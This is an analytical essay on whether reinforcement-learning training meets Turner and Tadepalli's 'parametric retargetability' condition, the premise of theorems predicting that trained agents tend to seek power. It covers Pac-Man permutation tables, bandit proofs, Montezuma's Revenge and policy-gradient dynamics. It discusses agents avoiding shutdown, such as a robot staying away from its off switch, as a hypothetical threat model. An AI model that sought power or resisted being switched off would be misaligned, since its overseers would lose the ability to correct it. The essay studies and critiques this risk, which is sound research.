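# Do reinforcement-learning agents trained by gradient descent meet the conditions of parametric retargetability?

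## What retargetability means and what a training process must do to have it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts, and the rule that takes it from observations to actions is its policy. A reward function assigns a number to each result the agent might bring about. Training runs the agent many times and adjusts the policy so that results with high numbers become more frequent. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and gradient descent adjusts it by repeatedly calculating which way to change each of the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) and changing them slightly in that direction.

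A few theorems concern what reinforcement-learning agents will tend to do under a wide range of rewards. The worry behind them is that agents with quite different goals might all seek power, because staying switched on and keeping options open makes many goals easier to reach. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for optimal policies, which collect as much reward as the environment allows. Real training seldom yields an optimal policy, so in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with another property, parametric retargetability. Roughly, a procedure has this property if, whenever it ends in a small group of results, shuffling the numbers in its input could redirect it to a larger group. They proved that such a procedure favours the larger group under most shufflings. They also speculated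 that reinforcement learning, with the reward function as the input, is or will become such a procedure. The proof takes a few lines, but it is much harder to establish whether training by gradient descent satisfies its premise, and what would establish this depends on the premise's exact wording.

### Six ways to value three outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli introduce the idea with a version of the game Pac-Man reduced to a single decision. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he lives and can finish at a cherry or an apple. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the cherry and the apple. Going right counts as seeking power in the rather thin sense that B is the larger set and Pac-Man must stay alive to reach anything in it.

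Now give the agent a utility function, a list of what each outcome is worth to it, and let it take whichever outcome is worth most. Let the values be 10, 5 and 0. A permutation moves those values around among the outcomes without changing the values themselves, and three values have six arrangements:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Where the agent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
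| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

Pac-Man dies in two of the arrangements and survives in four. This is unsurprising, since the 10 can be assigned to any of three outcomes and two of them are fruit, but another way of getting the same count generalises. Swapping the values of death and cherry in the top row gives the second row, and swapping those of death and apple gives the third. Pac-Man survives in both. The same two swaps turn the other death row, (10, 0, 5), into the bottom two rows, where he also survives. Each death row therefore produces two survival rows, and no survival row is produced twice.

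That pairing does not require the agent to choose well. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli apply other decision rules to the same six arrangements. An agent that always takes the *least* valuable outcome also dies in two cases and lives in four. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent picks at random, with odds that rise exponentially with value. At the setting they tabulate, it dies with probability 0.993 when death is worth 10 and with probability 0.007 or less otherwise, so the split is again two to four. Both rules depend only on the outcomes' values, so swapping two outcomes' values swaps the agent's chances of choosing them. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided that B contains several relabelled copies of A.

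A neural network in training does not appear to be a rule of that kind. The apple may be at the end of a maze while the cherry is nearby, or the network may learn one kind of behaviour faster than another. Whether moving the reward changes the behaviour then depends on how the training works, and can't be settled by definition.

### The definitions and the counting proof

The general statement replaces the utility function with a parameter θ, which is any input whose entries one can permute. For example, θ could be a reward for every state of a game, or a weight for each kind of item the agent can collect. Θ is the set of parameters under consideration. The *orbit* of θ is the set of all permutations of θ's entries that belong to Θ. The table above shows one orbit with six members. Orbits grow fast as the number of different entries increases, and a parameter with ten different entries has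 3,628,800 permutations.

Let P(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure, given θ, ends in A. A parameter θ is A-favouring if P(A | θ) is greater than P(B | θ), and B-favouring if it is smaller. The size of the difference does not matter, so a parameter that leads to B 51 per cent of the time and to A 49 per cent of the time is B-favouring, as is one that always leads to B.

In the simplest version of the property, a procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every A-favouring parameter in Θ into a B-favouring one. The same permutation must work for all of them. If each A-favouring parameter could have its own permutation, several might be mapped to the same B-favouring parameter, and there could then be fewer B-favouring parameters than A-favouring ones.

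The stronger version yields a number. A procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations such that:

1. each of the n turns every A-favouring parameter in the orbit into a B-favouring one;
2. the permuted parameters still belong to Θ;
3. two different permutations among the n never yield the same parameter, even when they start from different A-favouring ones.

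Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem is that if a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit the B-favouring parameters outnumber the A-favouring ones by at least n to 1.

The proof works by counting. If an orbit has *a* A-favouring members, applying one of the n permutations to all of them gives a batch of *a* B-favouring parameters in Θ. These are all different, because a permutation can be undone and so never sends two parameters to the same place. Each of the other permutations gives another batch of *a*. The requirement of distinct results means that no two batches overlap, so the orbit contains at least n × *a* B-favouring parameters. In the Pac-Man table, n and *a* are both 2, which accounts for the four survival rows.

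Retargetability does not require utilities. One of Turner and Tadepalli's toy procedures takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and ends in A if the number is 1 and in B otherwise. Five permutations, each swapping 1 with one of the other numbers, turn the only input that leads to A into five different inputs that lead to B. Inputs that lead to B therefore outnumber those that lead to A by five to one.

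The theorem fails without the requirement that the results be distinct. Turner and Tadepalli construct a function over the three Pac-Man outcomes, with the values 1, 2 and 3, for which three arrangements of the values favour death and three favour survival. Swapping death with either fruit turns all three death-favouring arrangements into survival-favouring ones. If the two swaps gave distinct results, survival-favouring arrangements would outnumber death-favouring ones by at least two to one. The count is three to three because both swaps produce the same three survival-favouring arrangements.

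The theorem's comparison leaves out parameters under which A and B are equally probable. Turner and Tadepalli do prove that B is at least as probable as A in at least n/(n+1) of the orbit, but that fraction includes ties. Ties matter for the satisficer in their appendix, an agent that picks at random among all outcomes above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the values are 10, 5 and 0 as before. When death is worth 0, both fruits exceed the threshold and Pac-Man certainly lives. In the other four arrangements, death and one fruit exceed it, so his chances are even. Survival is therefore more probable than death in two arrangements, equally probable in four and less probable in none. The theorem holds (two is at least twice zero), although the larger set is strictly more probable in only a third of the orbit.

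Retargetability is always relative to Θ, the range of rewards under consideration, and a designer can change that range. Suppose designers only write utility functions in which death is worth 10. Then Θ contains only the two death rows of the table, no permitted permutation leads out of them, and even a perfectly flexible maximiser is not retargetable. The theorem also doesn't weight the rewards within Θ by how likely designers are to choose them, so "most permutations" is a count of reward functions and not a probability. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this objection to the 2021 theorem and, by extension, its successors. Its example is a man who might help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values the outcomes at 1 and −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the permutations under which she comes to harm, but hardly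 raises the chance that he harms her. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), calls this feature of the theorems "designer neutrality". The objection is a good one against reading the theorem as a forecast, but it leaves open whether training is retargetable.

### A property of the training process

Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the policy it produces.

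The training process maps a parameter θ, here a reward function, to a probability distribution over policies. The output is a distribution because the starting weights, exploration and samples of experience are random. Each policy, placed in an environment at a starting state, then produces a distribution over trajectories, which are sequences of events. Averaging over the policies gives P(A | θ), the probability that training on this reward ends with an agent that brings about A. A trained policy "seeks power", in the paper's sense, when its actions lead to states from which an optimal agent would do well on average across a wide range of reward functions. Such states usually give access to many others, which is why the set of outcomes that requires power tends to be the larger one.

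A trained policy usually no longer takes a reward function as input, so it has nothing to permute in the theorem's sense. The direct test is to train on one reward, check whether the result falls in A or B, then permute the reward, train again from the start, and see whether the result changes sides. Each reward needs several runs. If P(A | θ) is 0.6, a single run will land outside A four times in ten, so an experimenter with one run per reward would sometimes record a flip that permuting the reward did not cause. Editing the activations inside a trained network can also redirect it, sometimes dramatically, but does not change θ.

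The definition also does not require that the trained agent have reward as its goal, or any goal at all. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely to mean what an agent is after, and they cite Turner's argument that reward shapes a network through its gradients without ensuring that the network will optimise reward in new situations. This need not matter for retargetability. If rewarding cherries reliably produces agents that end at the cherry, and rewarding apples reliably produces agents that end at the apple, then the process is retargetable between those outcomes, whatever goes on inside the agents. It becomes a problem when the outcomes lie outside the situations that training covered, because the link between the training reward and the agent's behaviour may be weak there.

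For the same reason, inspecting an algorithm's code will not establish whether it is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli say that nobody can write down and evaluate the function P for a realistic training process, although this can be done for the maximiser in the table. They prove retargetability for a bandit algorithm (a learner that repeatedly faces a single choice), argue for it semi-formally in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and describe what they say beyond that as speculation.

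### Satisfying the condition trivially

Retargetability is sufficient for the majority of n to 1. Some procedures that nobody would think of as steerable also satisfy it.

An agent that ignores its utility function and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random counts as retargetable from death to survival. It survives with probability two thirds under every arrangement of the values, so there are no death-favouring arrangements for a permutation to flip, and the condition holds trivially. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the same case with boxes of cards in place of fruit, where a random draw disregards everything about the boxes except, perhaps, how many cards they hold. An agent that always picks B is also retargetable, for any n. Turner and Tadepalli's "stubborn" agent, which always picks A, is not retargetable,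 because every parameter is A-favouring and no permutation changes that.

The agent that always picks B and the agent that always picks A are equally insensitive to their parameter. They differ only in which option they pick, yet one meets the retargetability condition and the other doesn't.

This matters for reinforcement learning because training often fails, and a network that has learned nothing still behaves in some way. If that behavior lies in A, the failed runs count against retargetability. Turner and Tadepalli's example is DQN, a 2015 algorithm that explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. It never receives a reward from outside the room, so those rewards can't affect what it learns, and no rearrangement of the rewards will get it to leave.

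If the default outcome lies in B, however, failure to learn counts towards retargetability. Suppose a household robot has an off switch on the far wall. Let A be the outcome in which it has switched itself off by the end of the day, and let B be everything else. A robot that has learned nothing will wave its arms about and never reach the switch, so it ends in B under every reward function. The theorem's conclusion, that for most reward functions training produces a robot that stays on, is true of this robot, but that isn't evidence of a drive to survive. If the switch were on the robot's chest, where a flailing arm is sure to hit it, the same algorithm would no longer be retargetable from A to B, even though it had learned just as little.

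So a finding that most rewards led to the larger set is weak evidence by itself, because training might follow the reward or might not respond to it at all. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to include rewards that favour A and check that training on them produces A, since otherwise there are no A outcomes to flip.

### What partial failure costs

As stated, the definition allows no exceptions. In an orbit of three million rewards, a single A-favouring reward that does not flip is enough to violate it, and real training surely produces a few of those. The theorem still bears on real training, because the counting argument tolerates exceptions, which weaken its conclusion by an amount we can calculate. The corollary below is not in Turner and Tadepalli's paper, but their proof yields it with one change.

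Define the *flip rate* q of a permutation as the share of A-favouring parameters in an orbit that the permutation turns into B-favouring ones. The original definition requires q = 1 for each of the n permutations. Suppose instead that each has a flip rate of at least q, that the permuted parameters stay in Θ, and that the results remain distinct. If the orbit has *a* A-favouring members, each permutation now contributes a batch of at least q × *a* B-favouring parameters where it used to contribute *a*. The batches still do not overlap. There are n of them, and therefore

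number of B-favouring parameters ≥ n × q × number of A-favouring parameters.

With a single permutation, a high flip rate does not guarantee that most of the orbit favours B. Let n = 1 and q = 0.8, a flip rate that would look high in most experiments. The bound then guarantees only a ratio of 0.8 to 1, which is not a majority, and A can in fact keep the majority. For example, six outcomes with six different rewards have 720 permutations. Suppose that 400 of them favour A and 320 favour B, and that a certain swap sorts the 720 into 360 pairs, of which 320 contain one reward of each kind and 40 contain two that favour A. The swap flips 320 of the 400 A-favouring rewards, exactly 80 per cent, but most of the orbit still favours A.

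With more permutations, the bound tolerates a higher rate of failed flips. With n = 4 and q = 0.7, the ratio is at least 2.8 to 1, so B has at least 74 per cent of the parameters that favour either side, compared with 80 per cent if every flip succeeded. The bound guarantees B a strict majority whenever q exceeds 1/n. It depends on the sum of the flip rates, so the rates need not be equal. For example, permutations with flip rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 together guarantee a ratio of at least 1.4 to 1.

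When B is vastly larger than A, low flip rates can still add up to a large ratio. A thousand permutations that each flip one reward in a hundred would give ten to one. But a permutation can flip a reward only if training can find the outcome to which it moves the reward. Where failed runs end in A, a permutation that moves the reward to a place the agent never reaches will have a flip rate close to zero and add almost nothing to the sum. The bound therefore depends in effect on how many alternatives training can find, which may be far fewer than exist.

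Failed training can also violate the assumption that the results are distinct. The maximiser in the table always satisfies it. Every death-favouring arrangement has its 10 on death, so a swap moves the 10 to the cherry or the apple, and its new position shows which swap took place. This may not hold for a learner that sometimes ends in death when death is *not* worth most. Suppose it dies under (10, 5, 0), where death is worth most, but also under (0, 10, 5), where the cherry is. Swapping death and cherry in the first arrangement gives (5, 10, 0), and so does swapping death and apple in the second. If the learner survives under (5, 10, 0), an experimenter would record two successful flips, even though both produced the same B-favouring parameter.

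In the worst case, all n permutations map their flipped parameters to the same parameters. The guarantee then shrinks from n × q to q, which is no more than a single permutation gives and is never a majority. Experimenters who measure flip rates for several permutations therefore cannot add them up unless they also show that the permutations produced different rewards.

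## Proofs for simple learners: bandits and a game with many rooms

For a simple enough learner, we can calculate flip rates from the algorithm instead of estimating them by experiment. Turner and Tadepalli give a proof that one such learner is 4-retargetable, but one step fails for some settings of the learner. Repairing that step shows two different reasons why training might be retargetable, only one of which depends on training working well. Turner and Tadepalli also argue, less formally, about algorithms that play a video game.

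### Five arms and a hundred trials

The learner in Turner and Tadepalli's bandit problem chooses among five options, called arms, each of which pays a fixed amount. Set A contains arm 1, and set B contains the other four. The parameter u is the list of five payoffs, and Θ contains every list of five real numbers.

The learner keeps an estimate of each arm's payoff and follows the ε-greedy rule for T = 100 trials. On each trial, it pulls the arm with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and one of the other four at random with probability ε. Its learning rate is 1, so each new payoff replaces the old estimate. Since payoffs never vary, one pull makes an arm's estimate exact. After the last trial, the learner settles on the arm with the highest estimate. P(A | u) is the probability that it settles on arm 1.

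Suppose that arm i pays strictly more than the others. Once the learner has pulled it, no other arm it has tried can outrank it. (An untried arm with an inflated starting estimate could, but the greedy rule soon tries such an arm and corrects the estimate.) At worst, arm i starts with a low estimate and only exploration can find it. Exploration happens with probability ε and picks arm i one time in four, so each trial misses it with probability 1 − ε/4. All T trials miss it with probability (1 − ε/4)^T, and therefore

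P(settles on arm i | u) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T.

Turner and Tadepalli then say that this probability is approximately 1 at T = 100. If it is, the rest of the proof works as it did for Pac-Man. A list favours A only if arm 1 has the highest payoff, and each of four swaps moves that payoff to a different arm in B, which the learner then chooses. The learner is therefore 4-retargetable.

Whether "approximately 1" is right depends on ε, which the proof does not specify. With ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.92, which is good enough. With ε = 0.01 it is only 0.22, which is too low to show that the learner probably finds the best arm. At that ε, the bound first exceeds one half at 277 trials.

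A lower bound may be pessimistic, so I calculated the actual probability for a case where all the estimates start at 0 and all the payoffs are positive. The first pull is random and hits the best arm one time in five. Otherwise the learner stays with its first arm until exploration finds a better one, and it has 99 trials left. With ε = 0.01, it settles on the best arm with probability 0.38. So even when arm 1 has the highest payoff, the learner usually settles on another arm, and no list of positive payoffs favours A. The proof is wrong about what training does at this setting, although its conclusion is true.

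### A proof that needs no success bound

The conclusion still holds because the arms are interchangeable. Suppose that all five estimates start equal and that the learner breaks ties at random. Then the arms differ only in their rewards, so relabelling the arms and rewards together just relabels the result, a property called equivariance. If we swap the rewards of arms 1 and i, the learner is exactly as likely to settle on arm i as it was to settle on arm 1 before the swap.

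If a list u favours A, the learner settles on arm 1 more often than on all the other arms combined, so arm 1 has a probability above one half. After a swap with any of the four arms i in B, arm i has that probability, so the swapped list favours B. The swapped list still consists of five real numbers, so it belongs to Θ. Different swaps never yield the same list, because each gives a different arm a probability above one half, and no list can do that for two arms.

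This proves that the learner is 4-retargetable for every T and every ε. The argument doesn't depend on which arm has the highest reward, so it would work equally well for a learner that preferred low rewards. It also rules out collisions, in which two swaps lead to the same parameter. Collisions can invalidate the count when training fails.

The proof does not show that the payoffs have much influence. Before its first trial, the symmetric learner can only pick at random, so it meets the condition trivially, as the random Pac-Man agent did. With ε = 0.01 and positive payoffs, it still meets the condition trivially after 100 trials, since no list favours A. Subtracting a large constant from all five payoffs makes them negative. The starting estimate of 0 is then higher than any payoff the learner has received, so the greedy rule moves on to an untried arm after every pull. The learner tries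 all five arms within a few trials and almost always settles on the best one. Some lists now favour A, and swapping their payoffs redirects the learner. The proof treats both cases alike, although the reward affects training far more in the second.

### Competence or symmetry

Turner and Tadepalli allow any starting estimates, which is too broad. Suppose arm 1 starts at 1 and the others at 0, with ε = 0.005 and positive payoffs. The greedy rule pulls arm 1 first and keeps pulling it, because positive payoffs keep its estimate above 0. The chance that the learner never explores in 100 trials is 0.61, so it settles on arm 1 more often than not, and no change to the payoffs that keeps them positive can make another arm more likely.

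With ε = 0.1, the same biased learner finds the best arm with probability at least 0.92, wherever that arm is. As long as one arm is strictly best, the head start no longer determines which side wins, and the original proof holds.

Training can therefore be retargetable because it is competent, finding what the reward favours often enough to overcome its initial biases. It can also be retargetable, however incompetent it is, if it is symmetric, meaning that it has no bias between the outcomes in question.

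The symmetric route can tolerate some bias against arm 1, because the proof only requires that, for any list that favours A, moving arm 1's payoff to arm i makes arm i *at least* as probable as arm 1 was. Turner and Tadepalli state a general condition like this in their appendix, "increasing under joint permutation": relabelling the outcomes and the parameter together must never lower the probability. Their simplest lemma based on it requires this at every parameter, which rules out the bias. A swap undoes itself, so applying the inequality twice shows that the two probabilities are equal. The proof can tolerate bias only if one imposes the condition just on parameters that favour A.

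The competent route has trouble with ties. Suppose the biased learner with ε = 0.1 faces the payoffs (10, 10, 0, 0, 0). It usually finds both good arms and picks between them at random, but it nearly always tries arm 1 first, and in about 8 per cent of runs it never tries arm 2. It therefore settles on arm 1 with probability 0.54. Swapping the payoffs of arms 1 and 2 leaves the list unchanged, so that swap can't make the learner favour B. The orbit has ten members, one for each way of placing the two tens. The four that give arm 1 a ten favour A and the other six favour B, well short of the four-to-one ratio required. With more trials, the probability of 0.54 gets closer to 0.5 but stays above it. To prove 4-retargetability for a biased learner, one has to exclude lists with tied best arms from Θ as well as assume enough exploration.

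A more serious limitation is that symmetry between *actions* does not give symmetry between *outcomes*. Suppose Pac-Man faces a hundred levers, of which 98 kill him, one yields the cherry and one the apple. Let the learner treat all the levers alike, with ε = 0.1, starting estimates of 0 and positive values for all three outcomes. However those values are assigned to the outcomes, after 100 trials the learner settles on death at least 80 per cent of the time, because it seldom tries the other two levers. It is therefore equivariant over levers but not retargetable from death to fruit. After 10,000 trials it almost always finds the best outcome, whichever that is, and this competence makes it retargetable.

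Most environments are more like the hundred levers than the five arms, because some results take longer or more specific sequences of actions to reach than others. In such environments, the argument that training is retargetable has to rely largely on competence.

### Rewarding the last screen of Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether agents leave the first room. Set A contains the outcomes in which the agent stays there for the whole episode, and set B contains those in which it leaves.

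The answer depends on what the reward is attached to. At the start the player has five moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose, as Turner and Tadepalli do, that the other four are fatal. If the reward is attached to the first move itself, the problem is the same as the bandit, and most permutations favour one of the fatal moves. If it is attached to what happens later, most permutations favour the ladder, because almost everything that can happen later requires the player to be alive. The same algorithm could therefore tend towards death under permutations of one kind of reward and towards survival under permutations of the other. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful than retargetability over final outcomes.

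Turner and Tadepalli attach the reward to the screen the agent sees at step 1,000. In the first version, the reward function may assign any number to any screen, and the agent is an ideal planner that always ends on the highest-rewarded screen. Leaving the room opens up other rooms, more combinations of items and more possible scores, so many more screens require leaving than do not. Let n be the number of leaving screens divided by the number of staying screens, rounded down. Then there are n permutations that each swap all the staying screens with a different batch of leaving screens. They prove that the planner leaves under at least n times as many reward functions as it stays. They argue informally that the ratio is large, without counting screens.

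An agent might leave the room, come back, and end on a screen it could have reached without leaving. The definitions put such screens in the staying group, which can only understate how often the agent leaves, so the result still holds.

Turner and Tadepalli remark that an arbitrary number for every screen would look like random noise to a person, and designers write simpler rewards. Their second version has only four numbers, a weight for each kind of item. The reward for a final screen is the sum of the weights of all the items in the inventory. If a sword has weight 5 and a key has weight 2, an inventory of one sword and one key earns 7. If the four weights are all different, the orbit has 24 members.

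An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet gives three permutations, from which Turner and Tadepalli conclude that the ideal planner leaves under at least three times as many weightings as it stays. They state this for all weightings, but their proof concludes only for positive ones.

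### The key and the sword

Neither result so far concerns learning, since the ideal planner could in principle search every sequence of moves. For reinforcement learning, Turner and Tadepalli give a semi-formal argument. Suppose an algorithm can explore the first room and three rooms to its right, and the four weights are positive and all different. Within those rooms, an agent can finish with nothing, a key, a sword, or both. If the trained agent stays in the first room, they argue, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the agent would have left to get the sword. Swapping the two weights then makes it leave. Because the same swap works for every weighting under which the agent stays, the algorithm is simply retargetable.

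But the agent can hold both the key and the sword. If the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, staying earns at most 5 and leaving can earn 7. After the swap, staying earns at most 2 and leaving can still earn 7. An agent that makes full use of those four rooms leaves under every positive weighting. The algorithm therefore meets the condition only trivially, because there is no decision to stay for the swap to reverse.

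The swap matters only if the learner settles for less than it could have. Counting the 24 arrangements of four different positive weights shows how much depends on what the learner manages to do:

| What the trained agent does | Weightings under which it stays | Weightings under which it leaves | Effect of the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| never gets out of the first room | 24 | 0 | none of them flips anything |
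| fetches the key or the sword, whichever is worth more | 12 | 12 | key–sword always flips |
| fetches the most valuable of the four items | 6 | 18 | all three swaps always flip |
| collects everything it can reach | 0 | 24 | nothing to flip |

The agents in the two middle rows switch sides when the reward does. Those in the top and bottom rows end on the same side whatever the weights, like the agents that always pick A or always pick B.

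The argument also assumes that the agent learns how to get the sword whichever weighting it trains on. This may not hold in real training, since what an agent explores depends on what has already earned reward. Suppose that a learner finds the key early and stops exploring once fetching it earns a reliable reward. It fetches the key when the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, and it still does so when the weights are swapped, because it has never found the sword. Such a learner may be able to reach the sword, and would do so if nothing nearer gave a reward. The assumption therefore has to hold for both training runs, before and after the swap, and the algorithm's general abilities don't guarantee that.

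The weights must be different because no permutation changes a reward that gives every item the same weight. Turner and Tadepalli expect an agent trained on the all-zero reward to stay in the first room, and they point out that including this reward in Θ would alone make the algorithm non-retargetable.

### Rewards that training never encounters

The top row of the table is for DQN, which Turner and Tadepalli did not train on permuted weights. They infer what it would do from published experiments in which it scored zero at the game. It therefore never picked up the first key, which it needed to open a door and reach any other item. An item-based reward is also zero until the agent picks something up, so training on any set of weights would have given DQN the same signals as in the published runs, and it would have learned the same behaviour.

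The inference is good, and it applies to any algorithm that learns about its reward function only through the rewards it receives in the states it visits. Suppose we run such an algorithm twice with the same random numbers, on two reward functions that agree on every state visited in the first run. The first action is the same in both runs, so the first reward and the first change to the network are also the same. This continues to the end of training, so both runs produce the same policy. A permutation that only rearranges rewards among states that training never visits therefore cannot retarget the algorithm.

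If training rarely visits some states, the rewards there can have only a small influence. Let δ be the probability that training on θ ever reaches a certain group of states. Changing the rewards in that group can shift P(A | θ) and P(B | θ) by at most δ each, because training proceeds identically under the old and new rewards unless it reaches the group. The change can therefore reverse their order only if they were within 2δ of each other. If only one training run in a hundred ever reaches the second room, and agents stay in the first room 90 per cent of the time, no reward placed in the second room will make agents leave more often than they stay.

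A permutation can also move a reward from a visited state to an unvisited one, which does change what training receives. Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward of 1 for the initial state and 0 for everything else, on which any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If we swap the rewards of the initial state and the end of the game, an algorithm that never reaches the end receives 0 everywhere, so it has nothing to learn from and will probably stay near the start. Turner and Tadepalli judged in 2022 that most algorithms would fail in this way, but that one that explored enough would learn to finish the game. This pair of rewards makes a better test than the key and the sword, because even a perfect agent would stay at the initial state under the first reward.

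They use the same reasoning to explain why reinforcement-learning agents at the time were harmless. Those agents could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist being switched off, whatever the reward. The argument about unvisited states applies here only to the rewards placed on those states. A trained agent may still enter situations that training never covered, and its behaviour there depends on how its network generalises from the situations it was trained on. The rewards in those training situations can influence how it generalises. The argument also does not apply to a planner that can read the whole reward function, such as the ideal one above.

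Turner and Tadepalli contrast DQN with Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that solved the game. They call Go-Explore "even more retargetable" because they expect it to find a wide range of final inventories and record how to reach them, even when rewards are rare. This too is a prediction from what the algorithm can do, since they don't report permuting the weights and retraining it.

From these two cases they speculate more broadly that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. A good algorithm is one people can use for many tasks, so it must be possible to direct it towards many outcomes. Turner's dissertation says more flatly that useful training processes "are often retargetable".

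The examples partly support this conjecture. The learner with a hundred levers was not retargetable after 100 trials but was after 10,000. But the conjecture depends on where untrained behaviour falls. The lever learner began with a strong tendency towards A, which it overcame as it became more competent. The symmetric bandit is 4-retargetable before it has learned anything, so more training cannot make it meet the condition any better. In the table, an agent that learns to collect everything is more capable than one that fetches a single item, yet the flips between staying and leaving disappear. An algorithm can also improve by specialising. Building in the knowledge that keys open doors would raise an agent's score at Montezuma's Revenge without making it easier to direct towards anything unrelated to keys. The examples support a narrower claim, that when failed training ends in A, better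 exploration tends to raise the flip rate, because the agent can find more of the places to which a permutation can move the reward.

### From the limit to finite training

Some algorithms are certain to find an optimal policy if they run forever, and the 2021 theorem covers optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result also holds for sufficiently long finite runs. Let p_t be the decision procedure after t steps of training, and suppose that for every parameter its probabilities converge to those of some limit p. If p favours B over A by at least n to 1 in every orbit, they expect that "under rather mild conditions" there is a time after which p_t always does so too. Their example is value iteration, which repeatedly updates its estimates of how much future reward each state offers until they are correct. The starting estimates may be random, but their effect fades with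 time.

They do not prove the conjecture or say what the mild conditions are. For a single orbit, it is enough that the limit has no ties between A and B. If the limit strictly favours A or B at each member of the orbit, then each member has a time after which p_t favours the same side. An orbit has finitely many members, so the latest of those times works for the whole orbit.

Ties in the limit can make the claim false, as the bandit learner with a head start for arm 1 shows. With payoffs of (10, 10, 0, 0, 0) and unlimited trials, it settles on arms 1 and 2 equally often. The four members of the orbit in which arm 1 shares the highest payoff are therefore ties, which the theorem does not count. The other six favour B and none favours A, so the limit satisfies the four-to-one condition. After any finite number of trials, however, the head start still tips the four tied members slightly towards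 A, and the count is six to four.

One finite training time is guaranteed to work for every orbit in Θ only if the gap in value between the best action and the next best stays above some fixed positive amount across Θ. In value iteration, each round of updates multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much future reward counts. Suppose this factor is 0.99 and the starting estimates are wrong by at most 100. If the gap is at least 0.1 in every state, about 760 rounds guarantee that the agent chooses correctly. If the gap may be as small as 0.0001, the guarantee takes about 1,440. When Θ contains reward functions with arbitrarily small gaps, no finite number of rounds guarantees the right choice for all of them, and for the closest cases the starting estimates may still determine which side the agent ends on.

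## Mathematical results on policy gradients and neural networks

The bandit learner estimated each arm's payoff and pulled the arm with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods, now central to reinforcement learning, can work without such estimates. They adjust the probabilities of actions directly, by following the slope of the average reward. In the standard version, actions the agent takes more often get larger adjustments, so an action that starts out likely has an advantage unrelated to its reward. Whether a permuted reward redirects the agent depends on how long that advantage lasts. Several theorems address this for small problems, and the answer varies a good deal with the version of the algorithm.

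### A head start among three actions

Suppose the agent makes a single choice among several actions. It stores a number h(a) for each action a, called a preference, and the softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = e^h(a) / (the sum of e^h(b) over all actions b).

Following the slope of the average reward then means changing each preference by

change in h(a) = η × π(a) × (r(a) − average reward).

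Here r(a) is the reward of action a, the average is the expected reward under the current policy, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The preference for an action rises if its reward is above this average. The factor π(a) makes the preferences for likely actions change much more than those for unlikely actions, which hardly change.

Suppose A contains action 1, B contains actions 2 and 3, and the agent initially chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The table shows the first change in each preference, before multiplication by η, for one reward function and for the two made by swapping action 1's reward with that of action 2 or action 3.

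| Rewards of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.945 | +0.0495 | −0.0023 | −0.0473 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.86 | +0.036 | +0.007 | −0.043 |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.095 | −0.0855 | +0.0403 | +0.0453 |

Under the original rewards, action 1 is best and its preference rises. If actions 1 and 3 swap rewards, the preference for action 1 immediately falls. If actions 1 and 2 swap rewards instead, action 2 becomes the best action, but the preference for action 1 still rises about five times as fast as the preference for action 2.

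The update rule eventually corrects this. With η = 0.4 and exact averages, the probability of action 1 falls below one half after about two dozen updates in the bottom row of the table. In the middle row this takes roughly a thousand updates, and the probability of action 1 first climbs to 0.96, while that of the best action drops from 0.05 to about 0.03 before it starts to recover.

After a hundred updates, therefore, one of the two swaps no longer retargets the process from A to B, which is enough to reverse the theorem's conclusion. A is more probable than B in four of the orbit's six members, the two in which action 1 has reward 1 and the two in which it has reward 0.9. B is more probable only in the two in which action 1 has reward 0. So the smaller set, A, is more probable in most of the orbit, and no permutation makes the process retargetable from A to B. After a few thousand updates,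 A is more probable in two members and B in four, as would be the case for an ideal maximiser.

The flip rates of different swaps can't safely be added, because two swaps can lead to the same rewards, as happens in this orbit. After a hundred updates, each swap has a flip rate of 0.5, but both lead to the same two B-favouring rewards, so the orbit contains half as many B-favouring rewards as A-favouring ones.

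### How long the head start lasts

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, for a single choice with exact gradients, softmax policy gradient converges to the best action from any starting preferences. After t updates, its expected reward falls short of the best action's by at most a constant divided by t, and they also proved that no better dependence on t is possible. The constant is proportional to 1/c², where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. In the slow row of the table, c is about 0.03, so 1/c² is about 1,000. If the three actions start out equally likely, the best action's probability never falls, so c is one third and 1/c² is 9.

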